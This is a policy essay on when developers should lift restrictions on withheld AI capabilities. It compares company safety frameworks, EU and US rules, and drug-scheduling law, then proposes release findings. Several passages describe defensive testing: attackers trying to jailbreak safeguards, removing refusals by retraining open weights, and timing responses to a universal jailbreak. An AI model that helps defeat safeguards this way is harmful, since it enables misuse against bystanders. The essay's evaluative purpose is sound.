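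The closest Anthropic comes to setting a release condition is in an appendix about competitors. If it has a model past the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But the commitment lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so the delay could end even if the model has not become safer.

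### OpenAI's and Google's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model at the High level. A model at the Critical level needs such safeguards during development too. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that assessed gpt-oss, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

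*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the current version, prefers the new structure to the old one but objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because one company could think that stopping 95% of dangerous requests minimises a risk sufficiently while another insists on 99.9%, and both could use OpenAI's wording.

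OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that after several days of tests on Astra, an upcoming model, the company "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Doubt was enough to put Astra in the top level, Critical, which is sensible when the danger may be severe. OpenAI could then release the model on either of two grounds. Further tests could show that it falls short of Critical, and outsiders could compare the results with OpenAI's written definition. Or OpenAI could decide that its safeguards are sufficient, but it has stated no standard against which outsiders could check them. By November OpenAI had a public model called GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis tested in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but nobody could have worked out the timing of its release from the framework alone.

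Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) also starts from capability levels at which a model could do severe harm unless the developer adds protections. Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, checks for signs of these levels throughout a model's life and prepares its response in advance. It involves outsiders "where required or appropriate", which leaves the company a lot of room to decide when to involve them.

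Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework raised the standard of security against misuse, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, describes the update as an improvement overall, but finds the new section on governance thin and says the framework still relies on "internal judgment with limited external accountability". Google's plan for Gemini 4 Argon fits that description because it depended on Google's own confidence in the model.

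### When a rival has already released

All three companies have written that their actions may depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* singled out this provision when the framework appeared. To lower its requirements, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that it might adopt the protocols only if others adopted similar ones.

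The argument for such clauses is that withholding a capability protects nobody once criminals can get it elsewhere. Withholding it may also do harm, since defenders who obey the rules go without a tool that attackers already have. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

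Developers can then use each release to justify the next. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 50. OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 60 and still be more protective than the rival. Forty dangerous requests in every 100 would succeed instead of one, possibly on a product with many more users than the rival's. A third developer could then point to two weakly protected models on the market and ask why it should do better than either.

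OpenAI's condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, and the clause will rarely matter if staff apply that condition strictly. But they would have to estimate how many attackers would have used the rival's model anyway, and a company losing customers to that rival has a reason to estimate high.

Anthropic uses procedure to counter the temptation to lower its standards. If an argument about marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, which otherwise needs approval from only two executives. If Anthropic relies on such an argument because risk across the industry is high, it must also explain how the comparison with competitors affected its assessment and what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the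 model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Having to publish all this will make it harder for Anthropic to lower its standards quietly, but the procedure doesn't limit how far it can lower them.

The appendix on competitors can also raise standards. If all the rivals with models past the automated-research threshold can make strong arguments for safety, Anthropic will delay its own models until it at least matches their protections. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay its models. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that good practice spreads this way, partly because job candidates choose the company that has it and tell the others why.

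A rival's release best justifies relaxing a restriction when the rival has published open weights, because nobody can recall them. The justification is much weaker when the rival runs the model on its own servers and could soon fix the safeguards. A clause that treats the two cases alike lets a company permanently relax its restriction because of a rival's temporary mistake, especially if the company responds by releasing weights of its own.

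### Who gets in early

In October 2024, Anthropic published plans to vet partners for trusted access on "their overall trustworthiness and the beneficial nature of their use-case". A vaccine researcher at a well-known institute would probably meet both criteria, while a reputable bank that asked for unrestricted help with virology might meet only the first. Australia's regulator considers much the same things when it authorises a particular psychiatrist to carry out a particular treatment plan.

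Vetting users takes the place of some other safeguards. Anthropic's policy from that month required the protections on generally available systems to withstand intensive attacks by testers. For sufficiently trusted users, it called for a combination of access controls and monitoring instead. The current policy still lists classifier exemptions for trusted users among its protections against chemical and biological weapons.

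Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all vet users for access to cybersecurity capabilities, and Anthropic does the same for the life sciences. A company can widen access by admitting more people, moving a user to a higher tier, or giving everybody an ability that only vetted users had, as Anthropic did when it let the public version of its model look for software flaws. The last step is the hardest to justify with results from vetted users, because they were admitted for seeming unlikely to misuse the model. A year without incidents among them is therefore weak evidence about the public. Their experience is better evidence of how useful the capability is and how often the ordinary safeguards interfere with legitimate work.

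### What governments require

The European Union comes closest to setting a binding release condition. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the European Commission can fine those that don't. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must comply another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed.

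A signatory decides in advance how much risk it will accept and releases a model only if the model stays within that limit. If the model exceeds the limit, the signatory must withhold, restrict or recall it as necessary, add protections, and reassess the risk before proceeding. These written steps for moving from restriction back to release are clearer than those in any of the three companies' own policies. However, the signatory both sets and applies the limit, which is a weakness, although it must report its reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

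California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is binding too. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but doesn't set how safe a model has to be. Companies keep their voluntary commitments partly separate from their legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets the Californian law and the EU code, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also covers the Californian law in a separate document. So where a company's own policy is stricter than the law, the company is mostly still free to change it.

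The federal government has relied mainly on cooperation. The executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for government access to frontier models before release. Officials can then learn what a model can do while its developer can still withhold it, but this access is a release condition only if someone is required to act on the results. Officials used export controls to make the Fable 5 suspension binding on Anthropic, but they had published no rule for lifting it.

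On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". They agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord is voluntary, but the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms less favorably, using the phrase "police yourselves".

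The accord now has deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors up to a month before they know those standards. Even good audits of internal controls would mainly show whether a company follows its own procedures, and a company can follow them all and still release a dangerous model.

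Outside monitoring may also achieve little if nobody can punish a company for what the monitors find. In September, Amodei compared METR's independent monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right about this difference, and it applies equally to auditors under a voluntary accord. Publicity still has some effect, but it works best on companies that already care about their reputation for safety, such as those that market themselves as careful.

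### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November Amodei called for legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and pacing of frontier development as a whole. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the assessments would cover internal training runs. That matters for withheld models because a company can use one internally for months without giving customers access. Amodei also wants a federal law to be "primarily" a floor, so that states can go further in most areas, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

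The speed limit is the most specific proposal. After training a significantly more powerful model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Anyone with access to the company's records could check whether it had waited, so the rule is easier to enforce than a demand for a strong argument. But the wait would end on schedule even if the model were dangerous, unless testers used the time to look for particular problems and somebody could extend the wait if they found any.

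Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general releases, while Nolan and Lotz report that the company had delayed the training itself. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. This is better than the open-ended wait for Voice Engine because the company has to reassess its decision at a set time. However, the company still judges its own progress, and the news reports don't mention any result that would satisfy it.

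David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry's leading companies shape the rules for their own benefit. The charge has some merit. Audits and resident evaluators cost a rich company relatively little but could keep a smaller competitor out of the market. The charge is also harder to dismiss because Anthropic's own trial is much shorter than the wait Amodei suggests for everybody.

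Sacks's objection applies less well to the speed limit, because only a developer with a significantly more powerful model would have to wait, and its rivals could use the time to catch up. Amodei himself called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law could also exempt small developers from the more expensive duties. The objection is a good reason to examine who would have to pay for each rule, but it doesn't show that companies should keep deciding for themselves.

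### Which rules say how a restriction ends

| Rule | Does it bind? | Stated condition for relaxing a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary | Only for delays tied to competitors: for example, a delay while Anthropic leads ends with a strong argument for safety or the loss of its lead |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Voluntary | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, with no figure; OpenAI may require less after a rival's release |
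| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | Voluntary | Google must address severe risks at set capability levels, and largely judges for itself whether it has |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act binds; signing the code is voluntary | Yes: add protections and reassess until the risk is within the limit the developer set |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Binding | None; developers must follow the frameworks they publish |
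| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Directs federal agencies | Early access for government, but no known test result that would permit release |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | None among its main terms, which cover controls, audits and board oversight |
| Amodei's proposals of November 2026 | Not law; Anthropic is trying a shorter wait | A waiting period that ends after a fixed time |

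## Which drug-scheduling factors carry over to AI capabilities?

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, said the administration was studying a process for releasing new models once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called for something similar in October (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). Both were referring to the FDA's approval process, in which a company must show that a new medicine is safe and works before selling it.

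Scheduling is a separate branch of drug law for substances that officials already consider dangerous, so it is a closer match for a withheld capability. But Congress wrote the eight scheduling factors for chemicals, and some of them don't suit software.

The comparison works only if a single capability, such as finding software flaws, takes the place of the drug. A whole model would be a poor match because it can have dozens of capabilities, most of them harmless. The table lists accepted medical use last because it is a finding, while the other eight entries are factors.

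| In drug law | Nearest AI question | What someone could measure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential for abuse | How much more harm could a malicious user do with this than with existing tools? | Success at a harmful task with the model and without it | Needs changing |
| Scientific evidence of effects | What can the model do when nothing holds it back? | Capability tests, including tests after hostile retraining | Carries over |
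| State of scientific knowledge | How far can anyone trust those tests? | How often later testers find abilities that earlier ones missed | Carries over |
| History and pattern of abuse | How have people misused this capability so far? | Misuse of earlier versions and similar models | Needs changing |
| Scope, duration and significance of abuse | How many people would misuse harm, how badly and for how long? | Mostly forecasts | Needs changing |
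| Risk to public health | What could happen to people who never use the model? | Exposed systems, and how fast their owners repair them | Carries over, with more kinds of harm |
| Dependence | Do users come to need it? | Failed attempts to cut down; distress when it goes away | Carries over for companion products, fails for hacking |
| Immediate precursor | How cheaply could somebody turn this model into a dangerous one? | Money, time and skill needed for retraining | Carries over for open weights |
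| Accepted medical use | What good does it do legitimate users that other tools don't? | Controlled comparisons; results from vetted users | Needs changing |

### Potential for abuse and marginal risk

Officials judge a drug's potential for abuse partly by comparing it with other drugs. If a new opioid is about as prone to abuse as fentanyl, which is already controlled, that is a reason to control it the same way. AI developers also compare new models with existing ones, but they draw the opposite conclusion when the existing model isn't controlled. They have a reason to release a model that helps hackers about as much as one that anybody can already download.

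As with Kimi K3, the answer can depend on what the withheld model is compared with. Suppose that 10 out of 100 novices can complete some harmful task with a search engine, 25 with the best open-weight model and 30 with the withheld model. The withheld model enables 20 more people than the search engine does, but only 5 more than the open-weight model.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, give a six-step method for assessing marginal risk:

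1. **Identify the threat.** Name who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Establish how much of this harm people already do without open models.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** These may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Work out what the model adds, given the existing harm and defences.
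5. **Consider how easily defenders could adapt.** They may be able to use the same models.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.**

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent to be considerable, and the defences weak. Photoshop had existed for decades, and people had already used a Telegram bot to generate over 100,000 sexualised images of women, but open image models let non-experts produce convincing pictures of a particular person, and many run on a phone or laptop. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too.

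The verdict on hacking is now out of date. By 2026 Anthropic was withholding a model because of its skill at this task, and government testers had found that the open-weight Kimi K3 would help with attacks. The method has held up better because its last step is to state the assumptions behind the verdict, so readers today know which ones to check. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the latest tools, and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Most risk studies of the time were harder to update. Six of the seven that the team examined had an incomplete analysis.

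Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their method is not enough on its own to make release decisions. It can't weigh benefits against risks or count what people lose when a developer withholds a model, and it covers only dangers somebody has already thought of. So it can replace one of the eight factors, but the decision-maker still needs the others.

### What scientists know, and what they don't

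Evidence about effects carries over more easily than anything else in the Act, because evaluators can measure what a model does with a task much as pharmacologists measure what a drug does to the body. Evaluators even have an advantage, since OpenAI could retrain gpt-oss to be as harmful as possible and then test it, while a drug company could not test a deliberately harmful version of its medicine on volunteers.

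The state of scientific knowledge is a separate factor because officials sometimes have to decide before the evidence is complete. AI evaluators face the same problem. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier models, points to abilities that seem to appear suddenly as developers train larger models. Some researchers dispute whether these jumps are real or result from how the tests are scored, but a developer that tests infrequently will be surprised either way.

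How much is known also depends partly on what the rules require. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. If she is right, a developer that can't yet say how reliable its tests are may never have had to find out. The Act requires officials to consider the state of knowledge but doesn't specify whether ignorance should count for or against control. OpenAI settled that question for one model, Astra, when it treated the model as having critical hacking skills because the company could not rule them out. An AI version of this factor needs the same kind of rule, or a developer could treat missing evidence as evidence of safety.

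### Misuse before anyone has the model

When officials reviewed marijuana, they had plenty of abuse to study because people had used it for generations. A withheld model has no such record, and the closest substitutes before release are misuse of the developer's weaker models, misuse of rivals' models, and the behavior of vetted users, which is weak evidence of how the public would behave.

Evidence about a capability's problems improves after release if someone records them. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) gives an example from medicine. An FDA database of problems with medical devices revealed failures that depended on patients' race, and health officials then issued guidance on including a wider range of people in trials before approval. AI developers that run their own services could pool incident reports in the same way. But nobody can monitor the use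 of open weights, so releasing them produces the least evidence and is also the hardest kind of release to reverse.

The factor covering the extent and severity of abuse is also hard to apply to some AI capabilities, because their main danger is a rare disaster. Drug abuse mostly harms many people in ways officials can count. But if a released AI capability had a 1% chance each year of enabling a disaster, the chance of five years without one would be 0.99⁵, or about 95%, so a clean record would be likely whether or not the danger was real. Reports of past misuse can guide decisions about harms such as fraud or fake sexual images, as they do in drug law. For a possible pandemic, the decision-maker has to rely on tests and forecasts instead.

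### Harm to bystanders, and dependence

Risk to public health carries over if "health" is broadened to include things like hospital computers and bank accounts. However, much of the damage from heroin falls on the person who takes it, while the victim of a cyberattack or a cloned voice has usually never used the model. The AI Now Institute makes a related distinction between an AI system's users, who choose to buy it, and the people they use it on, who often have no say. A warning label of the kind that protects buyers of medicine would therefore not protect most victims of AI misuse.

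Dependence is the scheduling factor that least fits the capabilities developers have actually withheld. If a criminal uses an AI system to break into a hospital's network, the harm to the hospital doesn't depend on whether the criminal is addicted to the software. But the factor applies almost unchanged to companion chatbots and to services that imitate the voice of a dead relative. Researchers could ask whether users have tried to cut down and failed, whether they are spending more and more hours with the product, and how they cope when the company changes or withdraws it.

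Businesses can also become dependent, in a looser sense. After the Fable 5 suspension, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, observed that such episodes can disrupt companies worldwide that have built on these products. A developer can switch off a hosted model within minutes, but after a year so many companies may rely on it that doing so would be very disruptive. Developers therefore have reason to find problems while few people rely on the capability.

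### Models as precursors

Chemists can make many illegal drugs from ordinary chemicals with enough work. Congress therefore limited the last factor to immediate precursors, and it let the Attorney General schedule a precursor without separate findings about that precursor's own abuse or medical use. An open-weight model with trained refusals fits the description of an immediate precursor well, because attackers can retrain it to stop refusing. OpenAI did this retraining with gpt-oss.

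The word "immediate" needs an equivalent, since anyone with unlimited money could turn any model into any other. One way to set the limit is to compare the cost of converting a model with the cost of building one. Kapoor and colleagues estimated in 2024 that training Meta's Llama 2 family took about $6 million worth of computing. An attacker who could convert a released model of that quality for $5,000 would save nearly all of that sum, while one who had to spend $6 million on the conversion would save almost nothing.

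Controlling a precursor also stops being useful once everybody has it. Kapoor and colleagues think it is no longer feasible to restrict access to the underlying image models used to make fake sexual images. They recommend targeting the versions tailored for abuse and the sites that distribute them. This factor applies less exactly to hosted models. A company that lets customers retrain its closed model can face the same problem, but it can refuse the job or end the customer's access.

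### What would count as a legitimate use?

The DEA keeps a drug with no accepted medical use in Schedule I even if the drug is mild. Copying that rule for AI would be a mistake. Most software has no use that any profession would certify, and nobody thinks the maker of a harmless game should have to find one. Asking about a capability's use makes more sense once a developer has withheld it as dangerous. Someone should then be able to say what good its release would do, and for whom.

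The AI Now Institute argues that safety and effectiveness have to be assessed together, because nobody can tell whether benefits outweigh harms without evidence of the benefits, which it found to be lacking. It says this evidence is hard to get because makers of general-purpose AI seldom claim anything specific enough to test, whereas a drug trial has an agreed end point, such as fewer seizures.

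A narrower claim, such as "this capability helps virologists design vaccines", is easier to test. It would also justify access for virologists without justifying it for everyone, much as Australia allows MDMA for one illness and bans it for others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes giving virologists and others with a real need access to dangerous capabilities after an identity check, and revoking that access if they try to bypass the safeguards.

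Demand is the weakest evidence that a capability is useful, since people also want things that don't work. Results from vetted users are better evidence. They resemble the clinical experience that HHS counted in favour of marijuana, and trusted access has the advantage of being a lawful way to gather them. But the results need to show whether fewer attacks succeed. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, which is a bit like showing that a drug improves a blood test without showing that patients live longer. Anthropic admitted in October that the partners' work had not yet reduced the risk enough.

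A randomised trial would be better still. A developer could randomly assign half of a group of security teams to use the withheld model and the other half to use the best public model, then count how many serious flaws each half had repaired after three months. The difference would be the marginal benefit. Developers talk about marginal risk far more often, but they should compare both risks and benefits with what public models already make possible. A company that plays down a release's risks because Kimi K3 can already do the same thing should also subtract the good Kimi K3 already does from the release's benefits.

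Some benefits would remain after the subtraction. Kapoor and colleagues mention a team that needed a model without safety filters because it was simulating human behaviour, including toxic speech. Researchers also need old models to stay available so that others can repeat their experiments, but companies regularly retire closed models. Trusted access can provide a model without filters, but it helps others repeat experiments only if the developer keeps old models running.

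Even a well-proven use doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design*, Lawrence and Pozen (2026) blame the Controlled Substances Act for mass incarceration, for blocking access that people needed, and for enabling the opioid crisis. Prescription opioids had an accepted medical use, and registered doctors prescribed them. Anyone designing trusted access for AI should take seriously the risk that vetted professionals can also spread dangerous capabilities.

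### A drug stays the same

A tablet approved in 2010 contains the same molecule today, but developers update and retrain AI systems, and the data and surroundings in which people use them shift. Clinicians and researchers at a workshop on medical AI often compared AI with drug development, and *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) warns against taking the comparison too far because of this difference. For example, Fable 5 returned in July with what *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) calls "tighter guardrails", so a test result from mid-June no longer described the current product. Giving a model new tools, such as control of a web browser, changes it too.

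The drug-scheduling approach needs an amendment to fit AI capabilities. A decision about a capability could cover one combination of model, safeguards, tools and users, and lapse when any of them changes in a way that matters. Drug officials made a similar but smaller distinction when they scheduled Epidiolex separately from other cannabidiol.

Aviation may be a better guide than medicine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design and separately approves the manufacture of copies. *Certified Safe* takes most of its scheme from the FAA and warns that an AI company might win approval, then leave out the promised safeguards or deploy a different model.

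### Drugs run out, and weights don't

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic that contained a chemical used in antifreeze, without testing the medicine for toxicity. *Certified Safe* recounts that the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to track it down, and that more than 100 people had died by the time they had retrieved the remaining 234 gallons. The search could end because nobody could drink the medicine once inspectors had seized it.

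The analogy with drug scheduling fails for open weights. Quotas, order forms and steel vaults work for drugs because somebody can count the supply, but nobody can count the copies of published weights. If inspectors seized all but one copy, its owner could reproduce the rest within hours. Officials therefore cannot move published weights back to a stricter schedule, and controls can work only before the file spreads. The Biden administration tried this in January 2025, when it put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before its main obligations had taken effect.

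A hosted model is easier to control than a drug because its developer can log every request and close an account, whereas a pharmacist can't monitor each dose or cut off access to pills already dispensed. The developer loses this control if someone steals the model. *Certified Safe* cites research by RAND, a policy research organisation, suggesting that even heavy spending on security may not stop the best-resourced governments from doing so.

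### Rivals and speed

Critics of drug-style rules often argue that review would be too slow for AI. Hoque, in *You can’t recall AI like a defective drug*, notes that Anthropic shipped two major Claude releases within ten weeks and argues that a model would be obsolete before any pharmaceutical-style review could evaluate it. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a commentary from opponents of AI licensing, contrasts the 10 to 15 years a typical drug takes with the 10 to 15 months a model lasts.

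That contrast is misleading because the figure for drugs runs from first discovery to approval, and companies spend most of that time on research. The FDA's own review is much shorter. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 while the number of approvals rose. The improvement came after Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees, but the AI Now Institute warns that under this arrangement the FDA must regularly account for its budget to the companies whose products it reviews.

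The critics are right that nobody could copy the FDA's timetable, because even 9.9 months is too long for a model that lasts 12. But the need for speed only requires amending the process. Reviewers could begin during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes, and evidence about a capability could count toward the review of the next model that has it. Officials already issue temporary drug-scheduling orders much faster than ordinary rules.

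Competition between developers causes more trouble. When the DEA schedules a drug, the decision binds everyone in the country who makes it, and treaties oblige other countries to control many of the same drugs. A developer that withholds a capability restricts only itself, and a rival may offer something similar within months. A law could apply the same conditions to every domestic developer, but it could not reach a foreign company that publishes weights, and AI has no counterpart to the 1961 drug treaty. Until it does, people will be able to get around any AI schedule by downloading a foreign model, which is much easier than smuggling heroin across a border.

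### Applicant and judge

Drug law assigns the decision to HHS and the DEA, whose powers Marks (2025) describes as complementary, rather than to the company that profits from the drug. An AI developer usually runs the tests, interprets them, decides whether they are good enough and collects the revenue. Software does not require this arrangement. Drug companies had similar freedom until the deaths of 1937, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that several industries accepted rigorous outside checks only after a disaster.

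Some industry leaders have asked for outside review. In 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he wanted a licensing agency and "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed". OpenAI's own framework still has no such passing standard for safeguards. According to *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Hinton thinks AI companies should face at least the kind of requirement that drug companies face in having to persuade the FDA, which he says costs them around a billion dollars.

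*Certified Safe* describes what such a system might look like. A regulator would authorise the training of any very large model. During training, it would write a list of requirements, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. If the finished model met them all, the regulator would issue a document stating how the developer could deploy it.

*Certified Safe* counts the list among the main obstacles and cites *An FDA for AI?*, a 2024 paper by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, on the difficulty of making such a list complete. The AI Now Institute similarly thinks that identifying every possible harm of a general-purpose model in advance may be impossible, and that FDA-style rules suit particular applications, such as a tool for reading scans.

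This objection is weaker against a rule for withheld capabilities. A regulator that approves whole models must anticipate everything that could go wrong, but a developer that has withheld a capability has already identified the harm it fears. Anthropic didn't need a complete list of dangers to know that Mythos Preview could break into computers. Anthropic must provide proof about that danger, although a wider release may reveal others.

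Out of Control's main complaint is that too much caution also kills people. The FDA approved propranolol, a beta blocker used for heart conditions, three years after Europe did, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. By some estimates, delays with beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. An AI regulator, like the DEA, would get more blame for harm than for delay, which is a good reason to make it consider the harm of withholding a capability. But patients who wanted propranolol were asking to take a risk themselves, while the people most at risk from a hacking model have not asked for it, so a regulator has better grounds for making that model's users wait.

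*Out of Control* also argues that approval would favour big companies, which can afford the paperwork, and would be unconstitutional censorship in advance. The AI Now Institute, though much friendlier to regulation, agrees that the FDA's hurdles have hindered competition. On free speech, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* replies that even if the Constitution protects what language models write, an approval process would include enough legal safeguards for developers who feel wronged. Courts would have to settle the constitutional question.

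The White House backed away from Hassett's idea within weeks. Tech Policy Press reports that officials rewrote the draft order to forbid mandatory licensing, and that David Sacks still worried the voluntary reviews might eventually become compulsory. Fable 5 was then suspended, and the Cato Institute, which opposes FDA-style approval, concluded that the government had ended up with something worse, because the FDA must decide on technical grounds, under powers defined by Congress, and companies can appeal. With Fable 5, Cato wrote, "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the administration finished a voluntary framework for frontier models in early August but reportedly did not publish it.

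Three bills in Congress would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Of these, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to the FDA's approach, because developers would need approval before releasing any advanced model, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The company that profits from a release would no longer make the final decision about it. But if the regulator relied on unwritten professional judgment, as the FDA does for "potential for abuse", developers would need approval without being able to find out what the regulator requires.

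## What would a usable set of release criteria contain?

US drug officials consider eight factors when scheduling a drug, but they can't move it out of Schedule I until they find that it has an accepted medical use. A developer that has withheld an AI capability could similarly consider anything that seems relevant, but widen access only after making a few findings it had specified in advance. The candidate criteria below draw on what went well and badly with GPT-2, gpt-oss, Claude for Chrome, Mythos and Voice Engine. No developer or government has adopted them.

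### Five findings and the evidence for them

Before widening access, the developer would have to find that:

1. **The release adds little harm.** It adds less than a stated amount to the harm people can already do with other tools.
2. **The safeguards hold.** Skilled attackers with a stated amount of time can't get dangerous help from the system.
3. **Defenders are ready.** The likely victims have had a fair chance to protect themselves.
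4. **Somebody benefits.** A named group can do something useful with the capability that it can't do with public tools.
5. **The developer can notice misuse and stop it.** It can do both before serious harm spreads.

To estimate added harm, evaluators can give a safe stand-in for a harmful task to two similar groups, one with the withheld capability and one with the best public tools. The developer has to name the comparison beforehand, or it can pick whichever one makes the added harm look smallest. It should also compare the capability with the tools that existed on the day it was first withheld. Otherwise several successive releases can each add a little harm without anyone tracking the total. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends regular reviews for this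 reason.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a test that would suit a release criterion for safeguards. Outside attackers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and evaluators plot the number of answers each attacker has obtained against hours spent. A developer could promise to release the capability only if no attacker gets answers to more than 5% of the requests within 100 hours. The attackers should be paid large sums for succeeding and own no shares in the company.

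Defenders' readiness is harder to turn into a criterion because the developer doesn't control it. If OpenAI had made Voice Engine wait until every bank dropped voiceprints, it might have waited indefinitely. The software industry partly solves this problem with a deadline. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, even if nobody has repaired it. A developer could treat defenders as ready for a public release once they have repaired 80% of the serious flaws reported to them, or have had 90 days to do so.

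Evidence of benefit can come from randomised trials or from vetted users' results. Outsiders could test detection by posing as attackers among the real users, while the developer records how many it catches and how quickly. The developer should also measure how long it takes to switch the capability off. How quickly it must react depends on the attack. In an example simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk passes the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so a developer that reacts within one month is in time. They acknowledge that a month is too slow if an attacker needs only a few days.

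### Raising the bar from trusted access to open weights

| Finding | Trusted access | Public service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little added harm | Below the limit even if one vetted account falls into the wrong hands | Below the limit with safeguards on | Below the limit after hostile retraining |
| Safeguards hold | Identity checks and secure logins | Outside attackers fail for the stated time | Only protections that survive retraining count |
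| Defenders are ready | Not required if defenders are the users | Repairs made, or 90 days to make them | Repairs made and widely installed |
| Somebody benefits | A specific use by specific people | Results from trusted access, or a trial | A benefit that a hosted service can't provide |
| Misuse can be noticed and stopped | Logs, and accounts the developer can close | Detection drills and a timed shutdown | Impossible, so the other findings must hold without it |

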